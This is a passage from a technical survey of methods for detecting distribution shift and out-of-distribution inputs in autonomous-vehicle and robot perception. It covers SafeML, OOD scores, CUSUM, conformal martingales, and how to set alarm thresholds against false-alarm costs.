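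Permutation tests have the same weakness, because shuffling the frames destroys their order in time. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) shows how to adapt MMD with a *wild bootstrap*, which multiplies the terms of the calculation by random weights that change slowly over time. Neighbouring values get similar weights, which preserves their dependence. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) reports simulations with a related kernel test in which the permutation method's false alarm rate rose far above the intended 5% as dependence increased, while the wild bootstrap's rate stayed at about 5%. No calculation on a single window can show how much one street differs from another, so engineers also need windows from many separate drives.

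They could measure D on each of those windows, with the frames in their original order, and set the threshold above nearly all the results. This reduces false alarms but can make the monitor too insensitive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested this trade-off with other change detectors on real data streams. Thresholds set on shuffled data gave false alarm rates of 68% to 99% on two streams in their original order. Thresholds set on data in the original order removed those false alarms, but the detectors then had almost no power to find the errors the researchers had introduced. Dependence explained only part of the problem, since the streams also drifted on their own.

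A monitor can also use the order of the frames as evidence, whereas a test that ignores order would give the same result if the frames were reversed. *CODiT* (Kaur and Sridhar, 2022) describes a detector that learns how ordinary driving data change over time and raises an alarm when a sequence departs from that pattern. One of the paper's examples is a drifting car, whose motion is unusual even if the individual images are not.

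### How SafeML works

SafeML is a window-based method for monitoring classifiers. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, introduced it with tests on simple artificial data and records of network attacks. Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, extended it to images of traffic signs. The procedure has six steps:

1. *Build the references.* Engineers train the classifier on trusted, labelled data and store an ECDF for each feature of each class. A "stop" sign and a speed limit sign therefore have separate references.
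2. *Fill a buffer.* During operation, the monitor collects a set number of new inputs.
3. *Group the inputs.* The new inputs have no correct labels, so the monitor sorts them by the classifier's predictions.
4. *Measure the distances.* The monitor compares each group with the stored reference for its predicted class, using KS, Wasserstein or a similar distance. The traffic-sign version also resamples the data to estimate how easily each distance could arise by chance, and discards those that are not significant at the 5% level.
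5. *Apply the threshold.* The monitor compares the distances with limits that the designers set in advance.
6. *Act on the result.* If the distance is small, the car accepts the classification and stores a report. If it is slightly too large, the car collects more data or consults another source, such as a map. If it is much too large, the car asks its driver or a remote operator to decide.

Comparing recent data with a separate reference for each class should avoid alarms when only the mix of classes changes. For example, a road may have an unusual number of speed limit signs, but each sign may still look like those in the training data.

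The weakness is in the third step, because a wrong prediction puts the input in the wrong group. Suppose the classifier labels a 60 km/h sign as 80. The monitor then compares the image with the reference for 80 signs, and the 60 group loses an example that might have made it look unusual. If the other 14 images in the 80 group do show 80 signs, the mislabelled one can change the KS distance by at most 1/15, or about 0.07. With 15 new values, a test at the 1% level raises an alarm only when the distance reaches about 0.42. SafeML is more likely to detect an unfamiliar sign if the classifier repeatedly puts it in the same group and it differs from that class in the features the monitor uses.

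The traffic-sign experiment does not test this weakness. Aslansefat and colleagues used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of images in 43 classes, and trained a network that classified 98% of the test images correctly. It misclassified 15 of 450 images of signs showing a 60 km/h limit. The researchers compared these 15 images with the training images of the same sign and found the largest differences near the centre, where the number is. But they had selected the images by their true class. A monitor in a car would have sorted them by the network's incorrect predictions, possibly into several groups.

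The experiment also compared 2,700 colour values per image. With a 5% test for each value, about 135 comparisons would appear significant by chance even if the signs had not changed. Independent images are also slow to collect. A car may record 15 frames of one sign in a second or two, but these are highly correlated, and it could drive for hours before it passes 15 different signs of the same class.

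The theory behind SafeML does not show that its distance measures accuracy. Aslansefat and colleagues start from a classifier that separates two classes with a cut-off. The further apart the ECDFs of the two classes are, the fewer mistakes the classifier has to make. But SafeML measures the distance between training and operational data within a class, and the argument does not show how many errors that distance implies. Support for this link comes from experiments, and early results were mixed. On one artificial dataset, a weak classifier was right 59% of the time on average, but SafeML estimated its accuracy at 77% with the KS distance and 99% with a variant of the Wasserstein distance. The estimates were much closer for stronger classifiers.

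### Choosing the sample size and threshold

The first SafeML papers left the buffer size and threshold to the designer. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to choose both and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers recorded an autopilot with three driver profiles. The safe profile drove 30% below the speed limit and obeyed every sign, the moderate one drove at the limit and ignored half the signs, and the dangerous one drove 30% above the limit and ignored every sign. The researchers then trained classifiers to recognise the profile from the driving data.

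They chose the buffer size by *power analysis*, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size with a given probability. The largest number needed for any profile was 91, which they multiplied by 1.3 as a margin to get 120 samples, or four seconds at 30 frames a second. But a standard power analysis assumes independent samples. If successive samples had a correlation of 0.9, fading as in the earlier example, 120 of them would be equivalent to only about seven independent samples.

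To set the threshold, the team measured how far misclassified and correctly classified inputs lay from a sample of the training data. The misclassified inputs were consistently further away. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, the average KS distance was 0.083 for errors and 0.019 for correct results, and with two other types of classifier, the distance was about three times as large for errors. Since there were fewer errors, and small samples tend to give larger distances, the team repeated the comparison with equal numbers of each, and the errors were still further away. This is useful evidence that distance and error are related, but the team used the true labels to separate errors from correct results, which a car cannot do while driving.

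The researchers started with the average distance of the errors as the threshold and raised it in small steps to see how the rates of true and false alarms changed. They counted a batch of 120 samples as good if the classifier was right on 80% of it and as bad if the classifier was wrong on all of it. For the moderate profile, they found a suitable threshold for every distance except KS. For the dangerous profile, the balance of true and false alarms was much worse, and two other simulated towns gave similar results. Even the better results provide little evidence about partial failures, such as a batch in which half the answers are wrong.

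On the German traffic signs, SafeML's distances completely separated correct from incorrect classifications once the sample was large enough. The original network classified 99.73% of images correctly, which left too few errors to study, so the team removed one class of sign to create out-of-scope data. Accuracy fell to 97.5%, and most of the errors were images of the missing sign, which made the test easier. The result shows that SafeML can detect a group of signs the network never learned, but it is weak evidence that the method can detect ordinary mistakes on familiar signs.

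A year later, much the same team criticised SafeML's reliance on design choices and assumed distributions, as well as its computing cost. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, offered three repairs:

- Their new power analysis resamples the data instead of assuming a distribution. On the simulated driving data, it called for 140 samples instead of 120.
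- The *Epps-Singleton test* compares averages of sine and cosine functions of the data. Its threshold comes from a standard statistical table, so the monitor can avoid repeated resampling. It did not reduce the number of samples needed, and it was not among the most accurate measures in their tests.
- A fitted curve converts distance into an estimated error rate between 0 and 1. Designers can then choose different limits for different places, such as a stricter one near a school.

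To fit the curve, the team added artificial fog and frost to traffic-sign images and made batches of 50 with different error rates. They then tested the KS version on new images with the same corruptions. It rejected 11 batches, all correctly, and missed one that it should have rejected. When they replaced the fog with snow, it rejected 14 batches, seven of them wrongly, and missed three. With two kinds of blur that the curve had not been fitted to, it missed none but wrongly rejected five of 13. The estimate was therefore only partly reliable under new conditions, and drivers will meet conditions that nobody has simulated.

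The fitted curve did much better than SafeML's fixed thresholds. In a comparison on fog and frost with a stricter limit, the KS version missed 15 bad batches and wrongly rejected 16 good ones. The earlier SafeML threshold missed 97 and wrongly rejected 72, and a retuned threshold rejected no batches. The published counts imply different numbers of bad batches for different methods, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

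Even after the repairs, SafeML measures each feature separately and averages the results, which can hide a large distance in one feature. Farhad and colleagues used 11 features. If one had a KS distance of 0.55 and the others had a distance of zero, the average would be only 0.05. Separate KS tests with a Bonferroni correction would keep the large distance visible. The 2023 paper suggests measures that compare all the features together, but notes that they tend to require more computation. Its calibration method is also harder to apply to driving video, because shuffling frames into batches with every possible error rate destroys their order.

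Later work has done more to extend SafeML to new uses than to settle these questions. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists extensions to time series and internal network features, applications that include inspecting wind turbines with drones, and a German specification, DIN SPEC 92005, that cites SafeML. *Q-SafeML* (2025) describes threshold tuning as a remaining challenge, although researchers have proposed ways to automate it. The SafeML project's documentation gives no universally safe buffer size or threshold, so experts on each application must choose both. Even a well-chosen buffer takes time to fill, and Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that SafeML may respond too slowly to a sudden shift.

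## Scoring single inputs and combining the scores over time

A window test has to wait for its window to fill, whereas a monitor that scores each input separately can respond to the first unusual frame. Single scores are unreliable, however, because some ordinary frames score high and some unfamiliar ones score low. Monitors on vehicles and robots therefore often add up evidence from successive inputs before raising an alarm.

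### Scores from the network's output

A classifier's last layer computes a number for each class, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function converts the logits z_i into positive values that sum to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

The largest of these values is the network's confidence, and a monitor can treat low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input. It can also use the *entropy*, −Σ p_i log p_i, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. Both scores take almost no extra computation, but both are affected by the overconfidence described earlier. *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (Blei, Jourdan and Gählert, 2022) explains that this overconfidence makes the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

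Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 99.95%, and so do logits of 2, −6 and −7, although the network found much less evidence for any class in the second case. The *energy* score keeps this information:

E = −log Σ exp(z_i)

The energy is about −10 for the first input and −2 for the second, and the higher value means the second is less familiar. Energy fails when an unfamiliar input produces a large logit for the wrong class. For example, a life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a bus may produce as large a logit as a real cyclist.

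### Distances between features

A monitor can instead compare an input's internal features with those of the training images. The *Mahalanobis distance* from a feature vector *f* to class *c* is

d_c = √((f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c))

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is the distance to the closest class. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each deviation by that feature's standard deviation, so a deviation of 5 counts as 5 when the standard deviation is 1 and as 0.5 when it is 10.

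The formula assumes that the features of each class form a single cloud around their average. Suppose half the training images of cars were taken by day and half at night, and their features form two separate clouds. The average then lies in the empty space between them, and an input whose features fall there gets a distance near zero although it resembles no training image.

A *nearest-neighbour* score, such as the average distance to the *k* closest training examples, makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud of training features, but the monitor has to store those features and search them for every input. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider this infeasible for real vehicles. The score also gives false alarms on rare but acceptable scenes, which have few close neighbours. The *local outlier factor*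 reduces this problem by comparing an input's distance from its neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) applies it to a car's list of detected objects. More severe artificial faults in the list received higher scores.

Another method, *deep support vector data description* (SVDD), avoids the search by training a network φ to map ordinary images close to a fixed point *c*. The score is the squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖². Training can produce a network that maps every image to *c*, which makes the score useless. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists restrictions on the network that prevent this. It also reports a test on airport images where the training data contained aircraft and ground vehicles but no people. A combination of SVDD and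 an autoencoder, described below, recognised images of people as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of about 85%.

All these distances are exposed to the feature gap: an unfamiliar object with familiar features gets a small distance whichever formula the monitor uses.

### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. It is trained on ordinary images, so it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the squared difference between the image x and its reconstruction x̂, ‖x − x̂‖².

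The method can raise false alarms and can also miss real shifts. When Cai and Koutsoukos tested an autoencoder in CARLA, the score rose on a familiar road because the autoencoder could not rebuild a speed limit sign accurately. Koutsoukos observes that autoencoders reproduce fine detail poorly, even though that detail may not affect the driving network's output. To correct for this, he multiplies the error at each pixel by a *saliency map*, which shows how much each part of the image influenced that output.

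An autoencoder may also rebuild unfamiliar images too well. Kaur and Sridhar tested Cai and Koutsoukos's detector on simulated drives with added fog, snow and darkness, and its AUROC was 51% to 53%, close to chance. Another autoencoder reached 98% in snow but 41% in fog, so foggy images tended to score as more familiar than clear ones. Fog removes detail, which probably makes an image easier to rebuild.

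### Disagreement within an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task. The networks should agree on inputs like their training data, and may disagree elsewhere because nothing in training fixed their answers there. If p̄ is the average of their predicted probabilities and H is entropy, a common measure is

disagreement = H(p̄) − average H(p_m)

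where p_m is the prediction of network *m*. Suppose one network is certain that an object is a pedestrian and another is certain that it is a cyclist. The average is 50% for each class, with an entropy of 0.69, and the individual entropies are zero, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both networks instead give each class 50%, the disagreement is zero. The measure therefore separates conflicting answers from an ambiguity that every network reports.

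An ensemble fails when its members make the same mistake, which is likely if they share a design and training set. Running every member also multiplies the computation. *Monte Carlo dropout* saves memory by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, but still needs many runs per image. Blei and colleagues rule out both methods for small drones with high-resolution cameras.

### Many predictions in one image

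An object detector returns many boxes, and one image may contain familiar objects, unfamiliar objects and background. Blei and colleagues, who work on collision avoidance for drones, therefore score each box and apply two thresholds to its confidence. Boxes below the lower threshold count as background, boxes above the upper threshold count as known objects, and boxes in between count as unfamiliar objects. An oddly shaped hot air balloon should fall between the thresholds, because the drone must avoid it even if the network cannot classify it.

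The researchers measured how often the detector correctly marked unfamiliar objects, as a share of those correct marks plus all cases where it mistook unfamiliar objects for familiar ones or the reverse. This share was 18% with ordinary training. It rose to 56%, with no extra computation in flight, when they added a training penalty that applied unless the entropy on unfamiliar objects exceeded the entropy on familiar ones by a set margin. The unfamiliar objects in both training and testing were computer renderings, although from different 3D models, so the network may partly have learned to recognise renderings.

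A low false alarm rate can also be misleading for object detectors. Many detectors start from tens of thousands of candidate boxes, nearly all of them background. With 20,000 boxes per image, a rate of only 0.05% would still give the drone ten false alarms per image.

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so the monitor gets a score for each pixel. The edges of ordinary objects often score high, because a pixel between road and pavement could belong to either. Averaging the scores can hide a small hazard, because an object of 50 by 50 pixels fills only 0.25% of a one-megapixel image. If the monitor uses the highest score instead, a single noisy pixel is enough to trigger an alarm. As a compromise, the monitor can look for connected patches of high-scoring pixels above a minimum size in the area the machine is about to enter.

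### Familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations

A car that obeys traffic lights being carried on a lorry will brake on an open road, even though lorries and traffic lights are both familiar to it. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) defines such *semantic anomalies* as unusual or contextually invalid combinations of familiar elements. Its monitor uses a large pretrained vision network to compute features for each region or object in an image, and compares them with features from scenes the system handles safely. On simulated anomalies in CARLA, the object-based version performed about as well as GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, and also located the anomalies.

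A *vision-language model* such as GPT-4o can judge a scene from a written question, without a set of reference images. Its answers are sensitive to how engineers ask the question. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) calls plain prompting unreliable and proposes two steps. The model first describes the street, infrastructure, movable objects and environment separately, then uses the image and these descriptions to decide whether the scene is anomalous.

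These models are also slow. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes running such a model once or twice a second beside the main driving software. Each check takes about half a second, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 12.5 metres. Compressing the model makes it faster, but one compression method reduced its recall to 10.6%.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) describes a monitor that judges the car's action rather than the scene, since a car may handle an unusual scene correctly. A vision-language model is given a video that stops before the outcome and predicts what the car should do. A fixed rule then compares this prediction with what the car did. On 235 generated clips, the method caught 77% of the wrong actions with a false alarm rate of 12%. Asking the model to judge the video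 in one step caught 54%, with a false alarm rate of 7%. The clips came from only 15 families of scenarios, and a false alarm rate of 12% per clip would be far too high for a car that stops at every alarm.

### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) rule adds up scores that may be too weak to justify an alarm individually:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + s(t) − k)

Here s(t) is the score of the input at time *t*, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* lies between the average score of ordinary inputs and the average after a shift, so S tends to fall in ordinary conditions and rise after a shift. The maximum keeps S from going below zero. Without it, S could fall far below zero during a long ordinary drive and take longer to reach *h* after a shift.

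Suppose ordinary frames score 1 on average, foggy frames score 2, k is 1.5 and the threshold h is 5. In fog, S rises by about 0.5 per frame and reaches h after about ten frames. A single frame with a score of 4 raises S by 2.5, and about five ordinary frames bring it back to zero. But if light fog raises the average score only to 1.4, S still tends to fall, and the monitor may never raise an alarm.

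When the score distributions before and after a shift are both known, the best choice for s(t) is the logarithm of their ratio, with k = 0. This choice minimises the worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms (Guo and Su, 2025, *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*). Engineers seldom know what the scores will look like after a shift, so they may have to assume a smallest shift worth detecting.

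Raising the threshold *h* makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. This trade-off is favourable for one version of CUSUM. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) shows that the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with *h*, while its upper bound on the delay grows only in proportion to *h*.

An average time to a false alarm is a weak guarantee. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that controlling only the average still permits early false alarms. For example, a monitor that gives a false alarm in the first minute of half its drives and after 20 hours in the other half averages about ten hours. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) describes two stricter criteria, which limit the probability of a false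 alarm either within a set period, such as one mission, or over the entire stream of data.

### Conformal p-values and betting

Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm requires scores with a known distribution. *Conformal* methods provide them by ranking each new score against the scores of *n* trusted inputs that engineers kept out of training, called the calibration set:

p = (number of calibration scores ≥ the new score + 1) / (n + 1)

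With 99 calibration scores, an input that scores above all of them gets a p-value of 0.01. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so a p-value of 0.01 or less occurs at most 1% of the time. This 1% limit holds for any scoring function, but a bad one will not give small p-values to unfamiliar inputs.

Even a 1% false alarm rate per frame is too high for a camera. Cai and Koutsoukos warn that a detector relying on single p-values is oversensitive. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) also tests whether a sequence contains too many small p-values.

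The test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the p-values will be small. Each p-value multiplies the gambler's money by

e·p^(e−1)

where *e* is a setting between 0 and 1, not the constant 2.718. With e = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives 0.5 × 0.01^(−0.5) = 0.5 × 10 = 5. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the money unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. A process whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*.

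By *Ville's inequality*, a martingale that starts at 1 and never falls below zero has at most a 1/C chance of ever reaching a value C. If the monitor raises an alarm at 100, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long it runs. Three successive p-values of 0.01 would trigger this alarm, because they multiply the gambler's starting money by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

A larger calibration set allows faster detection. With 99 calibration scores, no p-value can be below 0.01, so no input can multiply the money by more than 5. With 9,999 scores, the maximum is 50, and two extreme inputs are enough for detection. Cai and Koutsoukos's formula for the p-value omits the 1 added to the numerator and denominator, so it can give a p-value of zero, which makes the multiplier infinite.

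The guarantee also makes the monitor slower to detect a shift that comes late. With e = 0.5, ordinary inputs typically shrink the money by about 18% each. After 100 of them, roughly four billionths of a unit remain, and the monitor then needs about 15 p-values of 0.01, instead of three, to reach 100. Restarting the bet whenever the money falls below 1 avoids this, and amounts to a CUSUM rule on the logarithm of the factors. Three p-values of 0.01 are then enough again, but *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* explains that the lifetime guarantee does not automatically hold with such restarts.

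The restarted test guarantees only that a false alarm takes at least C inputs on average. With one independent input per second, C = 100 allows a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Averaging ten hours between false alarms requires C = 36,000, which takes seven p-values of 0.01 to reach.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) keeps the lifetime guarantee by dividing the initial money among many gamblers who start betting at different times. Gamblers who have not started cannot lose their money. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and the paper proves that no method with the same guarantee can do fundamentally better. After 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary inputs, its monitor detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier martingales.

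### Why driving data break the guarantee

The fair-bet argument holds only if the calibration inputs and new inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent inputs from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive frames from one drive are not.

Suppose tunnels make up 1% of the calibration images and score higher than everything else. When a car enters a tunnel, every frame gets a p-value of about 0.01 or less. If the monitor has just started, it raises an alarm at the third frame, even though the calibration set contains tunnels. The monitor combines the three p-values as if they were independent, but they are all low because the car is in a tunnel.

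Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured how much dependence between successive forecast errors can raise the false alarm rate. They studied models that forecast the next 96 steps, so successive errors share 95 of their 96 target values. In a simulation with no shift, they set the alarm limit so that at most 5% of runs should give a false alarm. When each forecast had fresh target values, 2 or 3 of 60 runs gave a false alarm, compared with 58 or 59 when the values overlapped. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the 5% guarantee when the scoring formula was fixed and correct.

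A car's predictions of other road users overlap in the same way, although the data were not from vehicles. If the car predicts the next three seconds ten times a second, successive predictions share 29 of their 30 time steps. Waiting three seconds between scores would remove this overlap, but the scores would still depend on each other because the car stays in the same traffic.

A fixed calibration set can cause false alarms even when the inputs are independent. If the set contains too few high scores, all later p-values tend to be slightly too small, and Liu and colleagues explain that a gambler can profit from this bias even when no shift has occurred. Adding new inputs to the set reduces the bias, but after a shift, unfamiliar inputs also enter the set and make later ones look ordinary.

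Their monitor keeps the calibration set fixed and reduces the return on each bet to account for the uncertainty. With 1,000 calibration scores and a simple 99% confidence limit, this reduction is equivalent to moving the p-value by about 0.05. A shift that lowers the average p-value from 0.50 to 0.46 would then go undetected.

### Emergency braking and recency prediction

Cai and Koutsoukos combined these methods for a simulated car that had to brake for a stationary vehicle about 100 metres ahead. The car approached at 90 to 100 km/h, and a network estimated the distance from camera images. The researchers trained the network in light rain, then made the rain heavier. In one run, the distance error reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

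One monitor used an autoencoder to generate several versions of each frame and computed a p-value for each version. It combined the p-values into a martingale and fed the martingale's logarithm into a CUSUM rule. This avoids comparing successive frames, but all the versions come from one image, so ten small p-values may reflect a single unusual frame. Ville's inequality therefore does not limit the complete monitor's false alarms. A second design by the same researchers used SVDD and a short sliding window of frames, because correlated frames would make a martingale grow continuously even in familiar conditions.

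With ten versions per frame, the autoencoder monitor detected all 92 drives with heavy rain and gave no false alarms on the other 108. The average delay was 0.93 seconds, or about 25 metres of travel at 95 km/h. SVDD with a 20-frame window also made no errors and had a delay of 0.66 seconds. The researchers tuned the thresholds by search, apparently on the same drives. If every drive lasted about seven seconds, as one example did, the 108 drives without heavy rain total about 13 minutes, which is too little to establish a false alarm rate per hour.

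SVDD was also faster, taking about 2 milliseconds per frame. The autoencoder took 37 milliseconds for ten versions and 75 for twenty, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

In another experiment, lines painted on the road misled a network that steered the car directly. The monitors detected the lines in all 105 drives, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. The monitors responded to the unfamiliar pattern whether or not it was dangerous.

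*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) deals with correlated frames by taking one random image from each episode, such as a taxi run along a runway. Its monitor turns the classifier test described earlier into a series of bets. It pairs each new image with an old one, and a small network predicts which is more recent. A correct prediction multiplies the martingale by 1.46 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54, so the bet is fair if nothing has changed. With an alarm threshold of 100, the monitor needs at least 13 episodes to raise an alarm. The network keeps learning from new images, so it can recognise changes that did not occur in training.

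In a flight simulator, the researchers trained the network on morning and afternoon images and then showed it evening images in order. The monitor detected all 100 shifts and raised an alarm after 14.5 episodes on average, close to the minimum. An earlier conformal martingale took 161 episodes and missed 34 shifts. A version with features from a pretrained network took 37 episodes and missed one shift. With no shift, the new monitor gave two false alarms in 300 trials, within its 1% limit.

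The researchers also tested a robot that floats on a smooth table and imitates a spacecraft docking. They added a white strip to the docking target after each episode. The monitor raised an alarm at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30. Neither of the other methods gave a warning before the failure.

Recency prediction cannot protect a machine from a sudden hazard within an episode, and Luo and colleagues did not design it to. They suggest that a fleet could detect a rapid change sooner because each robot supplies its own episode. Thirteen aircraft could in principle provide the minimum evidence in one round of flights, but aircraft flying on the same afternoon share weather, so their images would not be fully independent. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) states that existing detection methods focus on a single type of shift.

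### Methods for dependent data

CODiT, Kaur and Sridhar's detector for unusual sequences, works on windows of 16 frames. It alters each window, for example by reversing, shuffling or speeding up the frames, and uses a network to predict the alteration. Large prediction errors suggest unusual motion or a camera frozen on one image. The researchers took only one calibration window from each drive to keep the windows independent.

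This leaves few windows for comparison. With 13 calibration drives, the smallest possible p-value is 1/14, or about 0.07, so CODiT repeats the test with 20 random alterations and combines the results. CODiT's guarantee covers one window. Extending it to a sequence would require a new calibration set for every window, which Kaur and Sridhar consider too demanding for real-time use.

Guo and Su model the dependence between successive errors in predicting the paths of other road users. They found that these errors switch between a low and a high level even in familiar traffic, so one fixed threshold suits neither a quiet motorway nor a busy junction. Their 2025 method estimates the current level from each error and adjusts the threshold. Their 2026 method compares pairs of successive errors with pairs from familiar driving, using MMD on blocks of 50 errors, and accumulates the differences with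 CUSUM. It can therefore raise an alarm when the errors switch level more or less often than before, even if the overall distribution of errors stays the same.

Ville's inequality itself does not require independent data. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses factors whose expected value is at most 1 given everything observed so far. A frame may therefore depend on earlier frames, provided the bet accounts for that dependence. The paper applies this to learned functions meant to certify that a controller keeps a machine within safe limits.

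Other methods derive such bets from a model of ordinary behaviour. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers a family of Markov processes, in which the next value depends only on the present one. One version limits the chance of a false alarm within *m* steps to m/A, where A is the alarm threshold, so a threshold of one million allows at most a 1% chance in 10,000 steps. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm for every process consistent with a stated model. The model specifies which distributions the next observation may have after each possible history.

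A model for a car might allow a long run of dark frames after the car enters a tunnel. If engineers leave tunnels out of the model, the guarantee does not cover them. If they allow too much variation, a failing camera may also fit the model, and the monitor will not detect it.

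## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the monitor

Every score needs a threshold before it can trigger an alarm. A monitor with good benchmark results can still raise too many false alarms to be usable on a vehicle, because the vehicle processes far more inputs than a benchmark contains and nearly all of them are ordinary.

### False alarms per hour

A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If every frame counts separately, a 1% false alarm rate means 360 false alarms an hour. An operator who accepts only one false alarm per 100 hours needs a rate of one in 3.6 million frames.

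This calculation treats the frames as independent, but false alarms come in runs, so 50 frames of low sun may cause one stop instead of 50. The acceptable false-alarm rate per frame is therefore higher, and engineers need long recordings of ordinary driving to measure how much higher.

Test results can differ greatly depending on whether alarms are counted per recording or per frame. For example, a monitor that gives one false alarm in every hour-long recording has a false alarm rate of 100% per recording and 0.003% per frame. *MarMot* (2023), which describes a monitor for self-driving software, counts at most one alarm per recording, on the assumption that later alarms have no further effect.

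Shifts are also rare, so most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its false alarm rate is low. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 comes from shifted conditions, and the monitor has 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. Out of 100,000 frames, it correctly raises an alarm on 95 of the 100 shifted ones and wrongly raises one on 4,995 of the others, so about 2% of its alarms are correct. Perfect recall would add five correct alarms, whereas a false alarm rate of 0.1% would make about half the alarms correct.

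Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins, and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in its performance. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) applies the same reasoning to inspecting structures for rare defects.

Recent detectors still have error rates that would cause frequent false alarms. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) describes a method that uses a large image model to confirm each object a detector has found. At its reported threshold, the method flags 5% of familiar objects and accepts 6.56% of unfamiliar ones. If errors were independent, it would flag at least one familiar object in about 40% of frames from a street scene containing ten of them.

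### Weighing a miss against a needless stop

A threshold should reflect the cost of each kind of mistake. If π is the share of inputs that need an alarm, the average cost per input is

cost = π × (1 − recall) × C_miss + (1 − π) × false alarm rate × C_stop

where C_miss is the cost of a missed hazard and C_stop the cost of a needless stop. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also recall, and the best threshold is the one with the lowest total.

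Suppose that, for the monitor in the previous example, a needless stop does one unit of harm and a miss does three. In 1,000 frames, its misses do 0.15 units of harm on average and its needless stops do about 50. With no monitor, the one hazardous frame would do 3 units, so adding the monitor makes the expected harm about 17 times as large. The monitor is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 53 times as harmful as a needless stop. A collision with a pedestrian is surely more than 53 times as harmful as a brief slowdown, but a sudden stop on a motorway can also kill someone.

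The same rule can apply to each input. The monitor should raise an alarm when the probability that the input needs one exceeds

C_stop / (C_stop + C_miss)

This limit is 25% if a miss is three times as bad as a stop, and 0.1% if it is 999 times as bad. The alarm can therefore be more sensitive when the fallback is gentle than when it is abrupt. The probability, which depends on how often shifts occur and what scores they produce, is hard to estimate.

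### An emergency brake and its monitor designed together

Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, designed a complete braking system by weighing the consequences of its errors. An object detector looks for vehicles and pedestrians in camera images from the CARLA simulator, while an OOD detector checks the same images. Either one can trigger the brakes, so adding the OOD detector makes the car less likely to fail to brake for a hazard but more likely to brake needlessly.

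The researchers defined risk as the sum of each failure's probability multiplied by its severity. They gave a severity of 3 to failing to brake, which can lead to a head-on collision, and 1 to braking needlessly, which can cause a rear-end collision.

Both networks had to share one small graphics processor, and the system discarded any result that missed its deadline. Larger images make a network more accurate but slower. The researchers searched for the image sizes, thresholds and type of OOD detector that gave the lowest risk without exceeding the average processor load of the object detector alone. They trained both networks on images with little or no rain and treated heavier rain as OOD.

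| Design | Frames per second | Lowest risk | Average processor load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector alone | 4 | 0.634 | 93% |
| With OOD detector | 3 | 0.274 | 66% |
| With OOD detector | 4 | 0.210 | 92% |
| With OOD detector | 5 | No feasible design | |

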